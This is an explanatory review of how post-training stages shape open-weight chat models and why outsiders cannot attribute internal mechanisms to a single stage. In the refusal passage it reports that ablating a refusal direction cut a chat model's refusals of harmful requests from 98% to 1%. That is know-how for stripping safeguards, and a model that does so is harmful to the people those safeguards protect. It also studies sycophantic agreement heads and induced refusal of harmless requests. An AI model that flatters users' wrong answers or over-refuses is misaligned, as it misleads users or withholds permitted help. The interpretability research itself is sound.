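# Which Post-Training Stage Produced a Mechanism? Attribution in Open-Weight Models with Undisclosed Recipes

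## What happens to a model between its base release and its chat release?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token, and repeats this step until it has a full answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that its developer publishes for anyone to download.

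Developers of open-weight models often publish two versions. The base model is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The chat model, also called the instruct model, is the finished assistant. Developers turn the first into the second through post-training, which usually consists of several training runs. Outsiders typically see only the final model, so it is hard for them to tell which run produced a particular behaviour or the internal mechanism behind it.

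### The base model

Pretraining optimises only the probability that the network assigns to the next token in its corpus. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained its models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, first on general text, then on a smaller portion richer in science, code and reasoning, and finally on long documents.

A network trained this way continues text well but follows requests badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Human raters preferred the outputs of the paper's post-trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

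Base models can also receive assistant-like training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" step of 100 billion tokens, before the base release, that deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning that precedes an answer). The Qwen team likewise added question-and-answer and instruction text, written by its older models, to the pretraining corpus. Some of what appears to come from post-training may therefore already be in the base weights.

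### The kinds of stage

A recipe is the full specification of post-training: its stages, their order, data, objectives and settings, and any merging or distillation. A stage is one continuous training run within the recipe, with one objective and one data mixture.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each response token by token, much as pretraining does for web text. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fully documents one such collection of about 939,000 prompts. Its developers kept good existing responses from people or strong models and generated the rest with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After SFT, the model answers in the expected format. The objective treats an example's substance and phrasing alike, and it gives the model no information about what a bad answer looks like.

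Preference optimization supplies that information. Each training item is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The commonest method, direct preference optimization (DPO), maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better response and y⁻ is the worse one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the stage. The constant is β, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each bracket measures how far training has moved the probability of a response from its starting value. Only the gap between the two brackets matters, so the probability of the better response can fall as long as that of the worse one falls further. The trained model's answers lean towards whatever the judges favoured.

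In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the training text itself. It samples a response to a prompt, the response receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses likelier. The usual objective is the average, over the model's own responses, of

R(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the score and the KL term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It may also come from an automatic checker, an arrangement that Lambert and colleagues named RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR): in their setup a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer nothing. A response that the model never samples earns no score, so RL mostly works with what the model can already produce at least occasionally. For the same reason, as *Understanding the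 Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) stresses, an earlier stage changes the data that RL will train on as well as the weights it starts from.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. The simplest form is SFT on text that a stronger model wrote. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example, in which Meta sampled many responses from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, kept the best, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Developers use distillation partly because it saves compute. The Qwen team reports that distilling its small models took a tenth of the computing time that its full post-training sequence would have needed.

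Model merging combines the weights of several trained models, usually by averaging them, with no data or objective of its own. No training run directly produces the merged model. Ettinger and colleagues merged two parallel midtraining runs of their 32-billion-parameter base model. Lambert and colleagues tried averaging SFT runs that differed only in random seed. Their best merged model scored about the same as the best single run (60.2 against 60.1 points for the smaller model), and they kept the single runs.

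### One instruction, three signals

Tülu 3 uses SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and its data are public, so we can trace the same kind of request through all three stages. One example is a prompt stating that the answer "should contain exactly 3 paragraphs".

In the SFT stage, the prompt comes with an answer that GPT-4o wrote, and training raises the probability of every token in that answer. The three-paragraph structure is only one of the answer's many properties, and training pushes the model just as strongly towards its vocabulary and opening phrase.

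For DPO, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts of this type to relax one condition, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. The rejected response might be well written but wrong for the original prompt because it has five paragraphs. The two responses in a pair also differ in other ways, but a violated condition is the difference shared across nearly 20,000 pairs, so the objective trains the model to favor responses that meet the conditions.

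In the RL stage there is no example to copy. The model writes an answer, a short program counts the paragraphs, and the answer earns its 10 points or none. Tone and content have no effect on the score, and only the penalty for drifting restrains them. (The prompts in this stage come from a separate set, which attaches the same sorts of condition to older instructions.)

On IFEval, a benchmark of such checkable instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 after SFT, 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 after RL. RL started from a model that already satisfied most of the conditions, and the scores don't measure what it would have added to a weaker one, so the gains can't be read as each stage's share of the credit.

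### How recipes changed

Few recipes are now that simple. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) review four years of recipes and judge that their structure changed more in the last year than in the previous three.

InstructGPT, the 2022 model of Ouyang and colleagues, was trained in three consecutive steps. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 more. The reward model is a separate network, so only the fine-tuning and RL steps changed the final model's weights.

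Meta repeated the post-training stages of Llama 3 over six rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and ran SFT and then DPO on the results. The best models from one round generated data for the next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes a separate "code expert", a copy of the model that the team split off during pretraining and trained on a trillion tokens of mostly code. The team used it to help produce the more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples that went into SFT. A question about what "the SFT stage" of Llama 3 did is therefore ambiguous.

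A few months later, Tülu 3 returned to a linear sequence of stages. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects podcast that accompanies the survey, Lambert attributes this largely to the size of the Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 3 and could not staff a process as complicated as Meta's.

RL became the centre of the recipe with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages: SFT on a small "cold-start" set of reasoning examples, RL, SFT on filtered text sampled from the RL-trained model, and a second round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the second SFT stage started again from the base model rather than continuing from the RL-trained one. None of the first RL run's weight changes therefore survived, and the run affected the released model only through the sampled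 text. Whether SFT or RL produced R1's habits of reasoning depends on whether "produced" includes this influence through training data.

Most leading recipes no longer include DPO. Lambert guesses that it mainly fixed minor flaws left by SFT on other models' text, and that better SFT data made it unnecessary. Timbers suspects such changes were partly due to fashion, since NVIDIA saw large gains in a recent model from an old-style stage of RL on human preferences.

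In 2026 several developers adopted another design. They train specialists, each with its own SFT and RL in one domain such as mathematics or coding, and then train one general student from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which the specialist for each domain scores the student's text. Lambert and Timbers trace the method to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2, which has about six teachers; DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten. Lambert and Timbers argue that RL on many domains at once ends up improving some abilities while weakening others, and that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead combines three specialists by SFT on their written reasoning, and GLM-5 runs three kinds of RL one after another. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds some form of distillation widespread in this year's frontier recipes.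 When developers use specialists, much of the SFT and RL takes place in models other than the one they release.

### What a release contains

An open-weight release usually includes base weights, chat weights and a technical report. Some releases include less. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen3 32B has no released base model. Developers normally keep private the post-training data, the reward models, the checkpoints between stages and, in newer designs, the specialist teachers.

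Lambert and colleagues considered data and recipes the most important and least transparent part of post-training. In November 2024 they found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Disclosure does not seem to have improved much since. Hao, Wu and colleagues complain in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) that most published work still omits how the data was built and filtered. Even basic quantities can be uncertain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports "thousands" of cold-start examples, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more than 100,000.

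A few developers publish a staged release, which is a model family with a checkpoint after each post-training stage. Tülu 3 has one at three model sizes, with its data and code, and Olmo 3 has one that also covers pretraining. These releases are the obvious places to study what each stage does, but the models are unusual. Lambert concedes on Interconnects that their simple recipe no longer represents what the frontier laboratories do.

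### Attributing a mechanism to a stage

A mechanism here is an internal feature, direction or circuit that contributes to a behaviour. To establish one, a researcher has to intervene on the component and see the behaviour change, because correlation is not enough. Model diffing compares the internals of two related checkpoints to find what training changed. A base-to-chat difference is any measured change between the base model and the chat model, whether in weights, activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input) or behaviour.

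Stage attribution is the further claim that a particular stage produced, strengthened or removed a mechanism. Comparing the base and chat models is not enough to establish it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and finds a larger shift in the geometry of activations than a light RL run causes. The paper does not attribute the extra shift to heavier post-training. The chat version was trained with SFT, RL and distillation, and part of the shift may have come from giving a chat model plain text without its usual formatting.

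Intermediate checkpoints help narrow down which stage produced a mechanism, but they don't settle it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests OLMo 2 7B at its four public checkpoints on recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 at the two later checkpoints. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the information from the model's activations, rose from 79% to 95% after SFT. Because the probe was already fairly accurate on the base model, SFT may have strengthened an existing representation rather than produced a new one. The paper states that the comparison does not establish which stage formed the representation.

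The distinction matters to anyone trying to explain a behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies odd habits that models learn from parts of their SFT data and tracks them through the later Tülu 3 checkpoints. DPO and RL sometimes amplified and sometimes suppressed these habits, in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not eliminate them. An auditor who found one in the final model and attributed it to RL, the last stage, would search the wrong dataset.

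Even someone who only wants to fix the final model may need to know how it was trained, since there is some evidence that a model's training history affects how it responds to a repair. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, varying the proportions and the sequence of stages, and then tried to flip the resulting opinions. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Republican, one intervention at inference time flipped 10% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but 2% if the first stage had already made it lean Republican. An intervention on the weights flipped 36% and 20%, respectively. The effect of further training also depended on earlier training. A second round of SFT on balanced data could undo a leaning, whereas DPO on balanced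 data left the model close to where it had been. Models with similar final leanings therefore responded differently to the same repair, and the difference could not have been predicted from the final leaning alone. These results concern opinions on multiple-choice questions in one small model, which is a long way from an identified mechanism in a production system.

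## What does a comparison of base and chat model measure?

Most attempts at stage attribution start with the base and chat checkpoints, the two that an outsider can download. Researchers compare them in three main ways: subtracting weights, comparing directions in the activations, and learning one dictionary of features for both models. The methods differ in what they can miss and what they can wrongly report.

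### Weights, directions and dictionaries

The simplest comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. If W_base and W_chat are the same weight matrix in the two models, then

ΔW = W_chat − W_base

records the net effect of post-training on that matrix. The subtraction is exact and needs no test prompts, but the result is hard to interpret. A small change in one matrix may alter an answer while a larger change elsewhere does nothing visible. The number of weights that training can touch is no better as a guide. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights equal to 0.37% of the model's parameters. This shifted the model's activation patterns further than RL runs that were free to update every weight.

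The next method works on activations. A direction is a vector in the space of activations that separates two kinds of input, and researchers usually find one by subtracting averages:

t = mean of h(true statements) − mean of h(false statements)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The vector t can serve as a probe that classifies new statements by the side on which their activations fall. Adding t to the activations can also steer the model's answer. To compare two models, a researcher takes the direction from the base model and tests it in the chat model. If it classifies and steers as well as the chat model's own direction, the two models represent the property in much the same way. The researcher must choose the property beforehand.

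A crosscoder removes that requirement. It is a separate small network that learns a single dictionary of features, called latents, from the activations of both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For an input x, latent j has one strength fⱼ(x), common to both models, and two directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Apart from a constant, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations as weighted sums:

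base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

Training keeps the number of active latents small, which encourages each latent to stand for one recognisable concept. If bⱼ has a length near zero and cⱼ does not, the latent helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, and researchers class it as chat-only. The list of chat-only latents may not be an accurate inventory of what post-training added.

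### Shared features that look chat-only

Much of that inventory turned out to be an artefact of the training objective. The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse by adding a penalty for each one,

fⱼ(x) (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

where the bars denote length. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

One is complete shrinkage, which can happen when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping bⱼ above zero adds to the penalty and improves the base reconstruction only slightly, so training may push bⱼ to zero. The concept is still in the base activations, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

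The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction d with the same strength α. One shared latent adds α(‖d‖ + ‖d‖) to the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with direction d, add the same total, α‖d‖ + α‖d‖, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective doesn't favour the shared latent. The Gemma crosscoder contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with nearly identical directions. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different inputs, so in some cases the two models do seem to share a concept but use it in different contexts.

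Latent Scaling is a check for both errors. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent, with strength f(x) and chat direction c, and finds the multiplier β that brings β f(x) c as close as possible to some target y(x) over many inputs. Least squares gives

β = Σ f(x) [c · y(x)] / (‖c‖² Σ f(x)²)

To detect shrinkage, the researchers set y to the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. They compute β for each model, then divide the base model's value by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for a shared one. To detect decoupling, they repeat the calculation with the crosscoder's reconstruction as y. A high ratio in this case means other latents supply the same content on the base side.

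Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio below 0.5. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. They then trained a version that drops the penalty and instead caps the average number of active latents at 100 per token (BatchTopK). A concept split across two latents now counts twice toward the cap, so training favors a single shared latent. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

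The latents on the corrected list also had more effect on behaviour. The researchers added the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the distance from the chat model's real output. They took the 3,176 latents that scored as most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by score. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the upper half closed less of the gap than the lower half.

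The surviving latents are easy to recognise: one fires when the user states something false, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different grounds for refusal. But 40% of them fire mainly on the markers that the chat format puts between turns, so some apparently new concepts may reflect the format. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that even with the corrected crosscoder, they cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different inputs. A chat-only latent is therefore rather weak evidence that post-training created anything, though it is a good place to start an investigation.

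### What the base model can rule out

Comparing the base and chat models is better for ruling out post-training stages as the origin of a mechanism. The base checkpoint precedes all of these stages, so if the mechanism already operates there, none of them created it, whatever the undisclosed recipe was. Establishing this requires intervening on the base model to show that the same components do the same job there. It remains unknown whether a later stage strengthened, weakened or redirected those components. It also remains unknown how the base model acquired the mechanism, since its own training may have included instruction data.

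The reverse inference, from a mechanism's apparent absence in the base model to its origin in post-training, is much weaker. A researcher may fail to find the mechanism because the prompt format is unfamiliar to the base model or because the detection method is poor. Even a real absence would only show that something in post-training produced the mechanism, since comparing the two models can't separate the effects of individual stages.

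Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, report a fairly clean case of a representation that the base model already had, so Meta's post-training did not have to create it. They extracted a truthfulness direction from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six sets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. For each test set, they built the direction from the other five. The base model's direction classified the chat model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, never more than 2.3 points below the chat model's own direction. It also steered the chat model's answers about as well. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model fully reverses its true-or-false answer, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 and the chat model's own between 0.62 and 0.88.

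For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had much less effect on the chat model than the chat model's own direction. The researchers averaged each model's activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other to get that model's refusal direction. They tested both directions by removing them from the chat model or adding them to it. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own direction cut this to 1%, whereas removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, and adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%.

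These results do not show that post-training created refusal. The base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 59%. Du and colleagues also report that the chat model's refusal direction can make the base model refuse, in line with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues. Some of the machinery that turns such a direction into a refusal must therefore exist before post-training, though the direction that triggers it seems to have changed.

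The study's third model, which Du and colleagues describe as an intermediate model with SFT only, is the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. It started from the same Llama base model as Meta's chat model but was trained on different data, so it is not a stage in the chat model's training. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the Tülu checkpoint refuse 85% of harmless requests, against 8% for Meta's chat model. We can't infer from this difference what Meta's own SFT or later training did.

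Sycophancy is a case where a mechanism is present in the base model and also changes between the base and chat models. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion, for example that the answer is (B). To find the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, they took one head at a time and pasted its output from a run without the opinion into the run with the opinion. They then measured how far the model's preference returned to the right answer, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). Their control was a prompt with no opinion in which the correct answer had moved to a different letter.

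Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both situations, so they appear to retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Switching off a small number of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophantic answers and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

The researchers then repeated the search in the base model. Of the ten strongest late heads, nine were the same in both models. Regressing the heads' effects in the chat model on their effects in the base model gave a slope of 1.01, which means the effects were almost the same size. Of the ten strongest early heads, seven were the same, and the slope was 1.33. The chat model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified existing components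 that carry the user's opinion rather than installing them from scratch.

The claim about installation is well supported, because the researchers intervened on both models. The amount of amplification is less certain. Picking the heads with the largest effects in the chat model tends to exaggerate any gap, since some heads rank high partly by chance. The ten strongest late heads showed no such gap (0.118 against 0.117), which is somewhat reassuring. Some of the amplification may also come from the prompt format, because the opinion was worded the same for both models but was given in the chat format to the chat model and in plain text to the base model. If the amplification is real, any of Meta's six rounds of SFT and DPO could have caused it.

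### How much of the difference is chance?

Each of these comparisons uses a single run of the chat model's recipe. If Meta repeated its post-training with a different random seed, the effect of the opinion heads might double again, or it might grow by a fifth. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* measures this kind of variation on a small scale. It post-trains Qwen3-1.7B to write correctly formatted function calls, several times with each of three methods, and checks whether the trained models are further from the base model than from one another.

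Their measuring instrument is a co-activation graph. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are single-model relatives of the crosscoder, trained here on the base model only and then applied to every checkpoint. For each of 500 passages of general text, they translate the last token's activation at layer 14, and again at layer 22, into about 50 active features out of 32,768. An edge joins feature i at layer 14 to feature j at layer 22, with the weight

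wᵢⱼ = average over passages of zᵢ(x) zⱼ(x)

where z is a feature's strength. (Only the 2,000 largest products in each passage count.) The graph keeps the 10,000 heaviest edges. An edge records that two features tend to be active together, which does not mean that one drives the other.

The distance between two graphs, their displacement, is

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

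Displacement ranges from 0 for identical graphs to 1 for graphs with no common edge. Replacing x of the 10,000 edges gives a displacement of D = 2x / (10,000 + x), so a displacement of 0.06 corresponds to about 310 replaced edges.

A graph from the trained model alone can be misleading. After RL, 1% of the active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight, far more than a random reshuffling of weights produces, but the figure was already 42.7% in the base model. Someone with only the RL checkpoint could easily have reported the concentration as a signature of RL.

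The displacements for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

| Method | Distance from base | Distance between reruns | Runs further from base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0317–0.0336 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0317–0.0367 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 3 of 4 |
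| Light RL, 100–300 steps | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0 of 5 |

SFT moved the graph by 0.057–0.061 from the base model, clearly more than the 0.034–0.038 between reruns, so the overall shift is dependable. But the reruns were more than half as far from each other as from the base, and many of the edges that changed in one SFT model would not change in a second run. The overall shift also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where SFT runs were 0.044–0.045 from the base and 0.022–0.026 from each other.

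The effect of DPO was barely distinguishable from the variation between reruns. Its displacement barely grew from 12 to 60 steps, and the number of runs outside the rerun range went from three to one and back to three. An earlier version of the analysis had given zero, two and four, which looked like an effect that strengthens with training. The researchers later found they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and most of the run graphs on another. Rebuilding a graph from the same weights on different hardware moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as retraining the model. They rebuilt the graphs on one type of hardware and withdrew the claim.

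After 29 steps each, SFT had displaced the graph 1.8 times as far as DPO, and the two ranges did not overlap. This is the study's clearest contrast between methods, but SFT's learning rate was also ten times DPO's, so the result compares the methods as they are usually run and does not isolate the effect of their objectives.

The RL runs used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. None of them fell outside the rerun range, although the model had learned something, as accuracy on 100 held-out tasks rose from 53% to about 89%. The paper treats the result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence of no change. To see how a change could be missed, suppose that every run moves a distance s in a common direction and a distance n in a random direction of its own, at right angles to everything else. Each run then lies √(s² + n²) from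 the base, and any two runs lie √2·n apart. When s equals n, these distances are equal, so a shared change as large as the noise goes unnoticed. Graph displacement does not follow this geometry exactly, but a real change can be missed in the same way. The RL reruns also differed in length and in one case in reward, which widens the range that a real effect has to exceed.

### Why a handful of reruns certifies so little

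With four reruns, SFT's displacement was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between runs. Because the six distances between reruns all come from the same four runs, this figure does not suggest an extremely small probability of chance, as it usually would.

The paper's argument treats the base model, for the sake of the test, as if it were just another run. There are then k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints, where k is the number of reruns. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if it lies further from every other checkpoint than any two of the others lie from each other. No two checkpoints can both be the odd one out. If A and C both were, take any third checkpoint G. A's status would make the distance from A to G larger than that from C to G, and C's status would make it smaller. So at most one of the k + 1 checkpoints has this property, and under the assumption each is equally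 likely to be the one. The chance that it is the base model is therefore

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

however large the gap. Four reruns give at best 1/5. Reaching the customary 0.05 takes 19, all of them outside the range. The researchers later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 lay further from the base (0.057–0.064) than any two lay from each other (0.030–0.039), which gives p ≤ 1/21. The assumption is itself a simplification, since the base model is the common starting point of all the runs and not literally one more of them.

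An outsider has only one run of a chat model with a secret recipe, so they can't measure the distance between reruns. Borrowing the range from another recipe is risky. SFT reruns with all of the model's weights trainable lay 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far as reruns with the small adapter. A displacement of 0.06 would be larger than the distances between the adapter reruns but smaller than those between the full-weight reruns.

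### From displacement to mechanism

Even a reproducible displacement only shows which features are active together. The largest part of SFT's effect was on edges leading to a single layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, spaces and markup. These edges carried 63% of the weight that SFT dropped and RL kept. Although the edges lost weight, the causal link from boilerplate text to this feature was no weaker after SFT. When the researchers removed the contributions of source features at layer 14, the layer-22 feature's activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and by 5.7% in the SFT model.

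They also ran a broader test on 4,816 new prompts, with the analysis fixed in advance. They collected the source features that appeared only in the SFT graph's changed edges and those that appeared only in the base graph's. In each model, they replaced the contributions of one set with values from an unrelated prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. At 10,000 edges, disturbing the SFT-specific features changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much as disturbing random features that fire equally often (3.5 times by the median).

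To support a claim about SFT, though, they have to matter more in the SFT model than they did before. The decisive quantity was therefore a difference of differences:

J = [S(SFT model) − B(SFT model)] − [S(base model) − B(base model)]

S is the effect of disturbing the SFT-specific features, and B is the effect of disturbing the base-specific ones. If SFT had changed the mechanism as expected, J would be positive. It was slightly negative, at −0.027 for graphs with 5,000 edges and −0.016 for graphs with 10,000, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. This means that, relative to the base-specific features, the features SFT seemed to have introduced were slightly more important before SFT than after it. At 2,000 edges, the base-specific features had less effect than random ones, which failed a preset check, so the researchers did not interpret J there. They stopped using the word "rewiring"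 for what they had measured.

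## Why can one difference not be divided among several stages?

If a developer reran a secret recipe twenty times and got the same base-to-chat difference each time, that would rule out chance, but it would not show how much of the difference came from SFT and how much from DPO or RL. One reason is that a total does not determine its parts. The other is that the stages affect one another, which would remain a problem even for someone who had every checkpoint.

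### One total, many splits

When a recipe runs k stages one after another, each stage adds an update Δ to the weights, so

W_chat − W_base = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ

An outsider knows only the left side. Take a model with only two weights, trained with SFT and then DPO, whose total difference is (3, −1). Two of its possible histories are:

- SFT adds (2, −2), then DPO adds (1, 1).
- SFT adds (−1, 4), then DPO adds (4, −5).

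In one history SFT supplies most of the increase in the first weight. In the other, SFT lowers that weight and DPO more than makes up for it. Both end in exactly the same chat model, so no test of that model, however clever, can tell them apart. With n weights and k stages, the outsider lacks (k − 1) × n numbers, which are the contents of the k − 1 unreleased checkpoints. For three stages and 8 billion weights, that is 16 billion numbers. (The sum also presumes that the stages ran in a line, which branching recipes do not.)

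Some splits are implausible. An SFT run that left the model producing gibberish, followed by a DPO run that repaired it perfectly, would satisfy the equation, but no real recipe works like that. Knowing how training behaves therefore rules out some splits, but it would have to rule out far more to leave only one.

### The same problem in behaviour

In the standard idealisation of preference optimization and RL, the stages' effects on behaviour add up to a single total, just as their changes to the weights do, so the model's answers can't be used to separate the stages either.

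Both methods trade reward against distance from a reference model, and β sets the price. *EXACT* (2026) sets out a short proof, which it credits to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), that for any β above zero exactly one distribution over responses is best:

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r₁(x, y)/β₁) / Z₁(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, r₁ is the reward and Z₁ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. DPO has the same optimum, with the reward implied by the preference pairs.

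Now let the next stage use π₁ as its reference, with its own reward and its own β. Substituting one formula into the other, and repeating for k stages, gives

πₖ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + rₖ/βₖ)

The first and last models fix the sum in the exponent, up to a constant for each prompt, and nothing else about its terms.

For example, suppose the odds that a model refuses a request are 1 to 4 in the base model and 4 to 1 in the chat model, a sixteenfold rise. DPO may have doubled the odds and RL multiplied them by eight. Or DPO may have multiplied them by 32 and RL then halved them, because its reward penalised needless refusals. Both histories give the same final odds, so we cannot tell from those odds how much each stage contributed. We also cannot tell which stage ran first, because multiplying the factors in either order gives the same result.

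This derivation assumes that every run reaches its optimum, but real runs stop after a set number of steps. It also treats each prompt separately, although a single network handles all prompts and training on one prompt changes the answers to others.

It assumes, too, that each stage takes the previous model as its reference. If the developer keeps an older reference, earlier contributions fade. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the rule for successive updates within one algorithm. In simplified notation, with μ as the fixed reference and c between 0 and 1, it is

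πₜ₊₁ ∝ μᶜ πₜ¹⁻ᶜ exp(ηQ)

where Q is the estimated value of a response and η is the step size. If c is 0.5, only half of the change in log odds accumulated so far survives the next update. The final model then fixes a weighted sum instead of a plain one.

Rewards can also depend on earlier training. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026), a paper on control problems, applies the same multiplicative update many times, but the value in the exponent is estimated for the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. Something similar happens in post-training when developers train a reward model on samples from their latest checkpoint.

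SFT fits the formula only in a formal sense. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as a reweighting in which the logarithm of

(probability under the demonstrations) / (probability under the reference model)

takes the place of r/β. This breaks down if the demonstrations contain behaviour to which the reference model gives practically no probability, because the ratio then grows without limit. The reference model also appears in the denominator, so if an SFT run starts from an RL-trained model and fits its demonstrations perfectly, the earlier RL term cancels. The model answers as the demonstrations do, whatever came before.

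Even in the idealised case, where each stage contributes a single term, an outsider cannot recover the terms. The complications do little to help, and most of them make a stage's effect depend on neighbouring stages.

### Later stages can undo earlier ones

Comparing only the base and final models makes it hard to see changes that cancel out. If an ability scores 60 in the base model, 35 after SFT and 58 after RL, the comparison shows a loss of two points, so post-training seems to have barely affected the ability.

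*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that in its experiments, RL after SFT mainly restored the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, which SFT had damaged, and did not create a new ability. If SFT had run for too long, RL could not restore it. Someone who had only the models from before SFT and after RL would miss both the damage and the repair.

Even when a behaviour returns to its base-model level, the weights may remain far from the base model's, so the mechanism behind the behaviour need not be the original one. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that RL moved the weights far less than the preceding SFT had. The paper concludes that RL is unlikely to reverse a large drift caused by SFT.

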